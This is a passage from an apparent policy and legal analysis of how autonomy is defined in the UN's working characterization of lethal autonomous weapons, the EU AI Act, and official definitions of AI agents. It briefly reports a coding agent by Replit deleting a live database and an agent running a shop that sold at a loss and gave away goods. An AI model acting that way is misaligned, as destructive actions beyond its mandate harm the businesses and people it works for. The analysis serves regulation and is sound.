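India wanted to replace "can" with "designed to". Under that wording, a manufacturer could design a drone for reconnaissance, add a small warhead and a target-recognition program, and maintain that the drone was not designed to attack by itself. Ireland called the proposal a loophole, and Mexico warned that it would exclude a whole range of weapons.

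Under the chair's recorded understanding, the words "is capable of" govern everything that follows them, and neither a system's main function nor its designers' purpose affects whether the characterization covers it. The chair, In den Bosch, added that the group had considered proposals framed in those terms and had not adopted them. A weapon that exists to defend a ship is therefore covered if it has the named capability, which is the result Czechia had wanted to avoid. The same applies to a machine whose main function is surveillance but that can also attack.

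Capability wording also covers an autonomous mode that nobody uses, such as a setting on the drone's fourth release that removes the wait for an operator's approval. Under paragraph 25, an inspector can examine the drone in a warehouse, find the setting and classify the drone before anyone has fired it. Under a test of actual use, the drone would fall outside the definition until a crew changed the setting, and the inspector would need battlefield records to learn that one had. This matters particularly for weapons, because armies seldom share their records and a review after the first strike comes too late to protect the people it hit.

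It is less clear which dormant capabilities count. One that can be switched on in a menu surely does. A function that the manufacturer has installed but locked until the customer pays for it probably counts too, since the code is already on board. A drone that would need a program that does not yet exist lacks the capability today, however easy the program would be to write. The text and the chair's explanation leave open whether a drone counts if it can receive updates by radio and its maker already sells the autonomous program to other customers. This may become the usual case for software-based weapons.

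The exclusion for chosen targets creates a further difficulty because capability is a property of the weapon, while the choice of a specific target is part of a particular attack. For example, a guided bomb might be able to search for any rocket launcher. The exclusion seems to apply when the pilot assigns the bomb to a launcher that the pilot has identified, but it does not apply when the pilot releases the same bomb to find any launcher in the area. Read literally, the exclusion would let a crew keep the bomb outside the characterization by choosing every target, so the classification would again depend on actual use rather than capability.

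The chair asked for the sentences to be read together, with capability as the deciding factor. On that reading, the bomb is always a lethal autonomous weapon system, and the exclusion covers only weapons that can only pursue targets people have chosen. This reading fits the purpose better, and it is the only one an official can apply when they must review the bomb before any attack. But it fits the wording poorly, because the wording refers to what the attackers have determined. New Zealand's delegate saw the ambiguity and asked that the exclusion, if it stayed, be understood narrowly and not exempt such weapons or uses from safeguards that would otherwise apply.

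### What counts as the system

Sari, whose study of target selection the previous section described, has criticised the adopted wording, mainly for replacing "functionally integrated" with "operating together". The criticism appears in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an October 2026 post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law.

Under the functional integration requirement, a component had counted as part of the weapon system only if the weapon needed it to work. Sari gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station was not part of the weapon system. But the two do operate together, at least in the ordinary sense of the words. The chair had told delegates that the simpler phrase "conveys the same meaning" and avoided a term that delegations understood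 differently. Sari doubts this. Engineers normally design a launcher and its missile for each other, while sensors, analysis software and weapons can work together in much looser arrangements that nobody planned as one system.

The composition of such a network can also change during an operation. For example, a radar might detect a vehicle, a program at headquarters might classify it, and a launcher might fire. If an enemy jams the radar ten minutes later, a passing drone might supply the images instead, and a different launcher might fire because it is closer. Both chains identify, select and engage a target, but they share only the program. Sari concludes that the combination that counts as the autonomous weapon system is not fixed and may be impossible to determine in advance.

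Sari thinks the emphasis on capability makes this worse. A sensor might count just because it can contribute to a targeting process that includes an autonomous weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that have joined the protocol to review the legality of new weapons before using them. If a camera or database becomes part of a weapon system, this duty might extend to it, and Sari finds it unclear whether the governments intended that.

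The sentence's wording partly answers this concern, because it requires the combination to be capable of all three tasks, so a camera by itself is never a lethal autonomous weapon system. Australia's delegate also told the group that the text was not meant to capture decision-support systems that only supply information to such a weapon. However, the main sentence does not state that understanding, and the group removed the phrase that best supported it.

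The objection about shifting networks is harder to answer, but the older phrase would have had a drawback too. An army could have kept its target-recognition program on a server far from any weapon and argued that the launcher worked without it. Each part would have looked harmless, although together they chose and struck targets with no human involved. Mexico had supported "functionally integrated" for a similar reason: it showed that the parts need not be physically joined. "Operating together" makes it more difficult to hide autonomy by dividing it among several machines. Sari accepts that such a broad approach is not necessarily a flaw. But it has no rule for where the system ends, so a reviewer cannot tell which version of a changing network to examine.

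### A consensus without a treaty

Paragraph 25 is not law. In den Bosch repeatedly called it a "working characterization", and sub-paragraph (c) leaves it open to future understandings. The December version of (c) mentioned the possible exclusion of certain types of system, which would let governments exclude missile defences later. Before the adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that the paragraph was descriptive, that the report created no new legal obligations, and that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

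Governments with such different definitions may have accepted so broad a text because it has no legal force and the duties attached to it were modest. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC praised the July draft of paragraph 25 as "workable and principled" and urged governments not to narrow it. But the ICRC found that the draft's other paragraphs lacked two rules it considers essential: a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and a limit to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. It warned that without additions of this kind, the text might merely restate existing law. A government therefore gives up little by accepting a definition that covers its missile defences, because most of the rules for weapons in that category already apply to them.

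Britain and China both welcomed the report at a preparatory meeting in September without mentioning their own earlier definitions, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (another automatic transcript). Russia also welcomed it but saw no convincing case for new restrictions. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the text fell short of the progress made in the talks but was enough to begin negotiating a treaty.

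The CCW's review conference was to decide on that in November. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, described two proposals made in October. Seven countries wanted to hold 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and produce a draft protocol, a binding addition to the convention, that year. The Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested completing a protocol by 2028.

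Neither proposal succeeded. The conference ended early on 21 November with a mandate for the expert group to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028. According to the legal news service Jurist, governments postponed choosing between a binding protocol and a non-binding framework until the drafting is finished. Farge (2026) reported for Reuters, in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, that around 100 countries had backed binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The expert group can therefore keep the September wording, narrow it or replace it, and any of the 128 member states can block the result.

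## The EU AI Act: a broad definition with duties tied to purpose

The EU AI Act excludes systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not cover the weapons in the last two sections. It also regulates civilian systems very differently. Its definition of an AI system mentions autonomy but requires very little of it, and its most demanding duties depend mainly on the purpose for which a company sells the system.

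### A definition with seven elements

Article 3(1) defines an AI system in one sentence. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide that sentence into seven elements. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act.

| Element of Article 3(1) | What meets it | What it excludes |
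|---|---|---|
| "machine-based system" | Hardware and software of any kind, including quantum computers | Procedures that people carry out on paper |
| "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | Producing an output that no human has specified exactly | Fully manual systems |
| "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | Learning during use, which is optional | Nothing |
| "explicit or implicit objectives" | Goals that developers wrote into the system, or that its behaviour reveals | Almost nothing |
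| "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Machine learning, or reasoning from encoded knowledge | Most ordinary software |
| "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | Any output of these or similar kinds | Very little |
| "can influence physical or virtual environments" | Moving a robot arm, or changing data in another program | Very little |

A system does not have to show every element of the definition all the time. The European Commission distinguishes between the phase when a system is built and the phase when it is used, and an element may be present in only one of them. A spam filter that learned from labelled emails during development is still an AI system even if it stops learning after that.

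### How much autonomy is enough

Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and some ability to operate without human intervention. The European Commission concludes that this excludes only systems that work "solely with full manual human involvement and intervention". A system still qualifies if a person types in every input, as long as it produces an output that nobody has controlled by hand or specified exactly.

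The online shop's assistant therefore qualified even when it only drafted replies for a clerk to correct, because the clerk had not dictated the drafts. A pocket calculator would arguably meet this element too, since the person pressing the keys does not specify the answer. If the Commission's reference to "some reasonable degree" of independence sets a minimum, its examples put that minimum so low that hardly any program would fail to meet it.

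The wording comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies. The OECD's 2019 definition of an AI system ended with a separate sentence describing such systems as "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The OECD's 2023 revision kept autonomy in a separate sentence, as one of the ways AI systems differ. The EU legislature moved the phrase into the main clause, making it a condition that a system must meet. Nearly every system meets it, so the move has made little practical difference.

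The Commission's original proposal for the Act, from April 2021, defined AI without mentioning autonomy. It covered software built with at least one technique on a list that included machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches, and statistical methods. An inspector could have applied the list by finding out how a program was built. However, the statistical methods would have covered a great deal of ordinary software, and new techniques could have made the list out of date. The final Act replaced the list with wording based on the OECD's definition, although recital 12 still names machine learning and logic-based approaches as the techniques that make inference possible.

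Other lawmakers have borrowed from the OECD definition. The Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI and human rights copies it almost word for word, including the separate sentence on autonomy. A California law of the same year defines AI partly as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy". Neither the treaty nor the California law sets a minimum level of autonomy.

### Inference decides which software is excluded

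The autonomy condition excludes so little that the definition relies on inference to distinguish AI from other software. A system infers if it uses techniques such as machine learning or reasoning from encoded knowledge to determine how to produce its outputs. Recital 12 excludes systems that only follow rules "defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations".

As a result, the Act can cover a system that acts less independently than one it leaves out. Suppose that instead of buying an assistant, the shop had its programmer write a short script that refunds every customer whose parcel arrives more than three days late. The script issues refunds with no human involved, but the Act does not cover it because a person wrote its only rule. The Act does cover an assistant that only suggests polite wording to a clerk. The ICRC's definition, by contrast, covers even a pressure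 mine, which contains no software.

The European Commission lists four groups of software that fall outside the definition, some of which infer in a narrow sense:

- tools that speed up or approximate mathematical optimisation, such as a model that helps a satellite to allocate bandwidth;
- basic data processing, such as sorting customers in a database;
- classical heuristics, such as a traditional chess program;
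- simple prediction, such as estimating tomorrow's temperature from last week's average.

Critics mainly object that this boundary is unclear, and the Commission's own examples support them. The Commission counts early medical expert systems, which drew conclusions from knowledge supplied by doctors, as AI. It excludes a chess program that searches through possible moves using rules supplied by its programmers, although the same guidelines list search methods among AI techniques. The Commission also suggests that long-established use may indicate that a system does only basic data processing, but how long a system has been in use reveals little about how it works.

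The uncertainty could seriously affect how the Act treats linear and logistic regression, two old statistical methods that the Commission mentions when it excludes optimisation tools. Banks have long used logistic regression to score borrowers, and credit scoring is on the Act's high-risk list. A bank could argue that its scoring program is not an AI system, even if the program refuses loans without any human involvement. A regulator could answer that the exclusion covers only tools that make a calculation faster, not tools that score borrowers. The guidelines do not settle the point, and the Commission considers it impossible to list everything that is and is not AI.

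### Why later growth changes nothing

A system that infers falls within the Act's scope if it has even a small degree of autonomy, and having more does not change this. The European Commission explains that recommendations become decisions when a system applies them automatically, but Article 3(1) covers both kinds of output, so a system that moves from advising to deciding remains in scope.

This closes off one form of autonomy creep. The drone manufacturer in the section on the ICRC's test could release four upgrades before the definition applied, but a provider of civilian AI cannot stay outside the EU Act by adding capabilities in small steps, because the definition covered its system from the start. The disadvantage is that regulators can never use the definition to detect a change, so any legal response to growing autonomy has to come from the rules that impose duties.

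### Which rules impose duties

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives the date when each part of the Act starts to apply.

| Rules | What brings a system or model under them | Apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | A practice on a list of bans | 2 February 2025; two added bans from 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose AI models | The ability to perform a wide range of tasks | 2 August 2025 |
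| Transparency | Interacting with people or generating content | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for some older content generators |
| High-risk uses (Annex III) | An intended purpose on the list | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products (Annex I) | Being a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026 and August 2027. The EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation of July 2026, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. The first of these standards appeared only in October 2026. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first original deadline. The regulation did not change Article 3(1).

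Transparency is the only part of the table where making a system more autonomous can easily add a new duty. The duty to tell customers that they are dealing with a machine applied to the shop's assistant only once it began answering them itself.

The bans cover practices such as inferring employees' emotions and scoring people for their social behaviour. Greater autonomy does not by itself make a lawful system illegal, although human involvement matters to at least one ban. A company may not offer a system that predicts whether someone will commit a crime solely from a profile of that person, but it may offer one that supports a human assessment already based on verifiable facts.

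The Omnibus added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the new text. A provider can break these rules even if generating such images is not the system's intended purpose. It does so if the system's design or capabilities make them a foreseeable and reproducible result and it has not built in adequate safeguards.

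This is a form of capability wording, and it partly specifies how accessible a dormant capability must be before it counts, which the UN's text on weapons does not specify. Under the EU's new bans, a capability counts if users can reach it "without requiring significant technical modification". The legislature was therefore able to write a capability test, but it did not use one for the high-risk list.

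### Purpose and the high-risk list

Annex III lists particular uses of AI in eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and essential services such as credit. Whether a system falls under the list depends on its intended purpose, which the provider sets through its instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documentation. The provider has to classify the system before selling it, so the classification cannot depend on how customers later use it.

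Under Article 7, the European Commission can add a use to the high-risk list if it falls within one of the eight existing areas and is at least as risky as the uses already listed. When assessing that risk, the Commission must consider how autonomously the system acts and whether a human can override it. Refunds for late parcels appear to fall outside all eight areas, so the EU would need to pass a new law to classify them as high-risk, however autonomous the software became.

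The rule for products works in a similar way. The Omnibus excludes components that only automate or add convenience, but a companion paragraph brings back any component whose failure would endanger health or safety. The rule therefore depends on the harm that a failure could cause, regardless of the amount of automation.

### Exemptions for minor tasks

A system with a purpose on the Annex III list can still escape the high-risk tier under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. It has to meet at least one of four conditions, and the European Commission gives examples of each in its draft guidelines on high-risk systems:

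1. The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for.
2. It improves the result of work that a human has already completed, such as flagging contradictions in a finished report.
3. It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, such as a teacher's inconsistent marking, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review.
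4. It prepares for an assessment, for example by indexing files or finding the relevant legal provisions.

These are function-based tests inside a system-based law. Like the ICRC's definition, they depend on which tasks a system performs, but they set a much lower threshold. The ICRC's definition leaves out a weapon that only recommends strikes, whereas a system on the EU's list loses the exemption for preparatory tasks if it recommends an outcome in a particular case. Even labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" for the decision-maker does not count as a narrow procedural task.

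A provider may point to human involvement as evidence that a task is minor, but it cannot exempt a system that evaluates people just by adding an approval step. This largely avoids the problem of nominal approval, at least for classification, because a regulator does not have to find out how carefully the human checks. In the draft's example, a background-check tool is high-risk. Its users formally review each result, but in practice the result heavily influences who advances.

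Providers assess for themselves whether they qualify. They must document their reasons and register the system in an EU database, a requirement that the Omnibus simplifies, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026). National authorities can later examine the assessment and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

A provider also cannot avoid the high-risk duties by dividing a system into modules that each look harmless. The European Commission assesses linked modules as one system if together they serve a listed purpose, and it treats groups of cooperating agents the same way. The shared purpose helps to show where the combined system ends, which the UN's phrase "operating together" left unclear.

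A system on the list that profiles people is high-risk regardless of the four conditions. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work, reliability or health.

### A CV tool that learns to reject

An imaginary company sells a tool to employers who receive thousands of job applications. Over five versions, the tool does more and more of the recruiter's work.

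| Version | What the tool does | What the recruiter still does | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Filing | Copies jobs and degrees from CVs into a searchable database | Reads and compares the CVs | No |
| 2. Checking | Also confirms professional licences in official registers | Reads and compares the CVs, and follows up missing licences | No |
| 3. Matching | Assesses how well each applicant's experience fits the job | Reads the assessments and draws up a shortlist | Yes |
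| 4. Ranking | Scores the applicants and names the top five | Decides whom to interview | Yes |
| 5. Rejecting | Turns away everyone below a certain score | Interviews those who remain | Yes |

The first two versions closely resemble tools that the European Commission lists as exempt. The tool moves into the high-risk tier at version 3, when it begins to evaluate people, although the recruiter still makes every decision. Under the draft guidelines, it is enough that an evaluation "appreciably influences the decision-making process", even if it does not determine who gets the job.

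After that, the tier stays the same. The step from ranking to rejecting increases the tool's autonomy more than any earlier step, but it brings no new set of duties under the Act. The provider would still have to reconsider its human oversight, which the Act requires for every high-risk system. The change may also matter under other laws. *AI Agents under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points to Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing.

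The rule on profiling does not make version 1 high-risk, because the tool meets only two of the three parts of the definition. It processes the personal data in CVs, and it does so automatically. Profiling must also aim to evaluate something personal about the applicant, and copying a job title into a database does not do that. The European Commission accepts that simply classifying people by a characteristic such as age is not necessarily profiling.

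The answer changes if the tool draws conclusions about the applicants. If version 1 had also tagged some of them as "natural leaders" or "good communicators" to make the database easier to search, it would have been sorting people by their supposed abilities, which closely fits the Commission's description of profiling. The tool would then have been high-risk from its first day, even though it ranked and rejected nobody.

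The European Commission exempts a tool that organises CVs in a database for recruiters to search, but treats as high-risk a sourcing tool that takes a recruiter's criteria, such as years of experience, and produces a shortlist of matching profiles. The two functions overlap, because a recruiter who searches the exempt database for welders with five years' experience also receives something like a shortlist.

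The definition of AI itself probably best reconciles the two examples. An ordinary database filter only applies the recruiter's own rule, so it involves no inference. If the provider replaces the filter with an AI search that shows the most "relevant" applicants first, the tool now ranks people. This small change moves it into the high-risk tier, but the provider may see only a better search box and not reassess the tool. An employer could cause a similar change by using the tool for a new purpose. A later section covers the rules for that and for substantial modifications.

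### Where the Act does name autonomy

Autonomy can directly lead to heavier duties under the rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many systems. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must assess and reduce that risk. A model falls into this category if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of computing work, or if the European Commission designates it.

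Annex XIII lists the criteria for designation. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the model's level of autonomy and use of tools can be decisive. In practice, this criterion matters mainly for smaller models, because the largest already qualify through the amount of computation used to train them.

The criterion also applies to the model, not to the agent someone builds from it. A developer can make an agent far more autonomous without changing the model, for instance by connecting the agent to a bank account or letting it work unsupervised for a week.

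A voluntary code of practice covers part of this gap. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how the code has providers test their riskiest models with tools attached and assess four risks in every case, including loss of control. But Gardhouse and colleagues add that a model's provider cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only when the model is combined with particular tools in a particular setting. The agent's developer knows more about that setting, but often less about the model.

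### An agent with no listed purpose

The same article opens with an agent that the high-risk list would probably not cover. Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending machine business in its office, choosing stock, setting prices and managing inventory. Claude lost money, partly by selling metal cubes below cost. In a later trial with better models and a second agent as "CEO", the business did much better in Anthropic's offices. But the same system gave away a PlayStation 5 and lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*.

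An agent like this is far more autonomous than version 3 of the CV tool, because it makes and carries out decisions for weeks. But running a shop is not a purpose listed in Annex III, so a company that sold such an agent in the EU would have few duties under the Act beyond transparency. The company could also let the agent negotiate with suppliers, sign contracts and manage the shop's savings without moving it into a higher risk tier. The agent would become high-risk if the company also offered it for a listed purpose, such as selecting the shop's staff.

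The draft guidelines are stricter for the many agents that have no single purpose. If a provider presents a system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission counts those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes such uses. A general office agent that does little more than draft emails could therefore be high-risk from the day of its release, while an agent whose provider clearly excluded high-risk uses in all its documents could stay out of that tier even as it learned to run whole projects.

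The Commission is particularly likely to count a high-risk use as intended if the system's capabilities make that use feasible and foreseeable. As an agent gains abilities, more of the listed high-risk uses become feasible, and its provider has to exclude them more carefully. Greater autonomy makes the wording of the provider's documents more important, but it does not itself change the system's risk tier.

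Before the draft, it was unclear whether authorities had to accept a provider's description of its agent or could look at how people used it. Gardhouse and colleagues welcome the "much-needed clarity" of the new rule on general-purpose systems. The rule is still provisional. The Commission intends to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026).

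### Whether agents need their own category

The European Commission says the Act does not need a separate category for AI agents, because its definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model are "sufficient to cover" them. It notes that people use "agent" for quite different kinds of software. But it calls its views on the subject "only preliminary", and has invited bids for work on evaluating the safety of agents.

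Nannini and colleagues agree that agents meet every element of the definition in Article 3(1). They think the legislature left out the word "agent" deliberately, so that it would not have to update the law whenever software design changed. In their view, an agent's legal position depends on the field it works in, the actions it takes and the people whose rights it affects. A customer service agent that pays refunds and a recruitment agent that ranks applicants may have nearly the same technical design, but normally only the recruitment agent is high-risk.

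Nannini and colleagues advise providers to begin with a full inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. An up-to-date inventory would record much of the growth that the Act's definition cannot capture, since every new connection would add an entry. But they conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements.

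Gardhouse and colleagues also accept that most agents are AI systems, but they doubt that the Act's rules suit agents. The Act assumes that a provider can say what a system consists of at release, that the system's risks then stay fairly stable, and that each company involved has a clearly defined role. These assumptions hold less well for agents. For example, the duty to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy makes sense for a credit-scoring program, because a bank can compare its predictions with what borrowers later did. It is much harder to say what accuracy would mean for an agent that runs a shop for a month. The duties that apply to a high-risk agent may therefore not fit what it does.

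The Commission's position on scope is convincing, but scope is easy to settle because even a program that only drafts emails is an AI system. It is harder to decide whether an agent's ability to plan, use tools and act without approval should bring duties of its own. Nannini and colleagues make a strong case against a separate category, since agents with the same design can pose very different risks. But if the law relies on purpose alone, a company can give a shopkeeping agent control of a bank account without taking on any new duty under the Act. A legislature that wanted to change this would need wording that separates such an agent from a chatbot, and several have begun to look for it.

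## Definitions of agentic AI: lists of features and the missing approval step

No binding law in the EU, the United States, China, South Korea or Singapore appears to have defined an AI agent or agentic AI by December 2026. Governments have published many definitions, but only in guidance, working papers and a failed bill. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) compares eleven public and private frameworks and finds that laws generally cover agents under broader terms, such as "AI system" in the EU.

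The United States came closest with California's SB 1106, a bill by state senator Christopher Cabaldon. It would have made the state list the agentic AI that its agencies use and consider such systems when analysing threats to critical infrastructure. The state Senate passed it 39 to 0. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group, expected it to be the first federal or state law to define agentic AI, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1106* (2026). GovBuddy's *SB 1106* (2026) lists no action after a hearing on 13 August, when another Assembly committee held the bill back. The bill lapsed when the legislative session ended on 31 August, the date given in *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026).

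China has official guidelines on AI agents but no statute. Three agencies issued the guidelines on 8 May, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). A statutory definition may follow, because the State Council's legislative plan for 2026 includes AI laws, according to PolicyCN's *Standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, defines AI systems, high-impact AI and generative AI, but as passed it does not define an agent. Singapore launched a governance framework for agentic AI, also in January 2026. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

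### What the official definitions require

The OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, a working paper from February 2026, compares existing definitions of both terms. All 18 of its sources mention objectives and outputs, but only four mention data or input, according to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*. Most also mention autonomy, and many, but not all, mention adaptiveness and influence on the environment.

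The OECD then offers its own wording for each term, summarised in *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*. Other public bodies separate the two terms too. One is the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), in *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026). The DRCF brings together the UK's regulators for competition, financial conduct, data protection and communications. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) summarises Singapore's version. *Agentic AI* (Darous, 2026), written for France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, compares several European definitions. They include one from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data.

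| Source | AI agent | Agentic AI |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | Perceives and acts on its environment "with a degree of autonomy", using tools as needed and adapting to change | Several coordinated agents that pursue complex goals over long periods |
| DRCF | An "increasingly autonomous" AI service that can directly affect the real world | Agents that behave and interact autonomously to achieve their objectives |
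| Singapore, in Mayer Brown's summary | Has "some degree" of independent planning and action | A system that plans across multiple steps by using such agents |
| European Data Protection Supervisor, in Darous's comparison | A single system that can perform certain tasks autonomously | A system that coordinates multiple agents |

None of these definitions sets a minimum level of autonomy. "Increasingly" is especially hard to apply, since an inspector would need a baseline to compare the service with. The DRCF didn't write its definition for enforcement, and its paper is not a statement of policy.

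The distinction between agents and agentic AI would matter a lot in a statute. The online shop's assistant, a single agent with access to the payment system, would not be agentic AI in the OECD's sense, but two cooperating agents that spent weeks writing a newsletter might be. Osmond and Jego call this a mistake, because the harm a system can do depends on what it has permission to do, not on how many models exchange messages. They think a law that applied only to multi-agent systems would create a safe harbour for single agents. The OECD wrote only that agentic AI "generally refers" to multi-agent systems, which describes how people use the term and does not propose where the law should apply.

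Darous draws the boundary at the ability to act on outside systems and change their state, so looking something up is not enough. ChatGPT only generated text when it came out in November 2022, and it gained web browsing in March 2023. From June 2025 it could connect to a much wider range of other applications, which matters more for Darous's boundary because the model could then act in them. The DRCF also holds that retrieving information does not by itself make a system an agent. Yet it includes recommender systems among possible agents because the key question is whether a service can take in data, make decisions and carry out actions, so a program that picks the next video could arguably qualify.

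### How a product falls outside a list

Many definitions of agents list features such as goals, planning, tools, memory and adaptation. If the drafter joins the features with "and", a product that lacks any one of them falls outside the definition.

The June 2026 version of SB 1106 worked in this way. It applied to "stochastic" AI, whose outputs involve an element of chance, if the AI was capable of all of the following:

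- pursuing multistep or abstract objectives by dividing up or delegating the work;
- carrying out actions, for example by running code, using external tools or making purchases;
- getting outside its own or its user's network or shell, the environment in which it runs commands.

Suppose a company tells an agent to tidy up its customer records. The agent plans the work, writes code and deletes records it classifies as duplicates. Both the agent and the database are on a closed network that the agent cannot leave. The agent has the first two capabilities but arguably not the third, so it would not be agentic AI even if it deleted every record. If the company then connected the agent to the internet to check postcodes, it would probably meet the definition. The committee's analysis includes a real incident from 2025, in which a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database with data on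 more than 1,200 executives.

CAIDP raised the same objection to the third item. It also opposed the word "stochastic", because an agency would have to establish how stochastic a system was before it could enforce anything. CAIDP's own proposal joined the items with "or" but required "multiple coordinated AI agents", so it would still have excluded the agent in the records example if that agent worked alone.

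The committee found the June definition "neither simple nor broad" and replaced it. The new version applied to a system that can divide up or delegate work towards a complex goal by itself, and that can act in the world. Running code and making purchases became examples, and leaving the network was no longer a separate requirement, so the records agent would have qualified. The system also had to be able to adjust its behaviour "rather than waiting for user instruction or consent", which made the lack of an approval step part of the definition. The drafting was still rough, and in the amended text that GovBuddy reproduces, the list of examples ends with "operating outside its own", without a noun.

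Definitions that include memory and learning have a different problem, because a strict reading of these words may exclude nearly every agent. Guidance from the Australian state of New South Wales describes an agent as software that "adapts continuously through learning". But as Osmond and Jego explain, the model inside a standard agent does not change during use. Its apparent memory is stored text that a program adds to the model's next input. The guidance therefore covers few agents if "learning" means changing the model, and many ordinary chatbots if saving notes is enough. China's guidelines also mention memory, alongside autonomous perception, decision-making, interaction and execution, according to Xinhua.

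An agent that reads last month's notes before each task may behave quite differently from one that starts without them, so Osmond and Jego overstate their point when they add that a system which stores such text "has not changed at all". But they are right that an inspector should look at what the developer chose to store and when the program retrieves it.

### One structural fact

Osmond and Jego want to replace these lists with an architectural definition, which depends on how the parts of a system fit together. They describe an agent as a model inside a loop:

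1. The model produces text.
2. The surrounding program reads part of that text as a tool call, such as an instruction to pay a refund.
3. The program executes the call in an outside system.
4. The program adds the result to the model's input and starts again, until some condition ends the loop.

They define autonomy as "the absence of a human confirmation step" between the model's output and the execution of the tool call. This definition is function-based, like the ICRC's test for weapons, but it applies to tool calls instead of the use of force. An inspector could apply it by reading the program's code and permissions.

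Osmond and Jego reject the phrase "varying levels of autonomy" because it puts a chatbot and a payment agent on the same scale, as if they differed only in how much a human was present. They think the two differ in kind. In their view, a very advanced model that only writes text has no agency, while a smaller, older one with permission to change a database may have a great deal. They therefore think the G7 countries were wrong to aim their guiding principles at "the most advanced foundation models". Their argument holds for agency, but a model's ability still affects how much damage an agent can do with the same permissions.

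Osmond and Jego's account contains two tests, whether a system has an agent's looping architecture and whether the approval step is missing, and these can give different results. A research agent that runs the whole loop while a person confirms every call meets only the first. The shop's assistant would meet only the second if it read a complaint, paid one refund without confirmation and stopped. Osmond and Jego do not say which test should prevail. For most legal purposes the second seems the better choice, because the payment affects the customer, the shop and the bank, while what the program does afterwards does not.

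They also use degrees themselves, calling some systems "highly agentic" and referring in their proposed definition to "minimal human intervention once objectives are set". That definition is largely a list, which includes planning, tools and adaptation. They drew it from the documentation of six developers, where they believed technical agreement was clearest. But Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, show that two of the six, OpenAI and Anthropic, define agents differently. OpenAI's definition requires an agent to accomplish tasks independently for the user, while Anthropic's requires the model to direct its own process and use of tools. A program that follows fixed steps and uses a model for one of them could meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's.

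### Partial approval, spending limits and later review

The confirmation test is easy to apply when a human approves everything or nothing. Most businesses will choose something in between, and the shop could set up its assistant in several ways.

| Arrangement | Does a human confirm before execution? | What the answer leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant looks up orders freely, but a clerk confirms each refund | Not for look-ups, but for every refund | That a refund matters more than a look-up |
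| It pays refunds under €20 without confirmation | Only from €20 | How many small refunds it can pay in a day |
| The limit rises to €200 | Only from €200 | That the largest unapproved refund is now ten times as big |
| It pays all refunds, and a manager reviews them the next morning | No | Whether the shop can get the money back |
| Each refund waits a day and goes out unless the manager objects | No | The manager's chance to stop it |

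In the first arrangement, it is unclear whether the system as a whole is autonomous. The test works better if the inspector applies it to each tool separately. The assistant is then autonomous in looking up orders but not in paying refunds, and a regulator could decide which tools matter. This gives a yes-or-no answer for each tool, but counting those answers reintroduces the difference of degree that Osmond and Jego reject, because a system with twenty tools it can use without approval has more autonomy than one with two.

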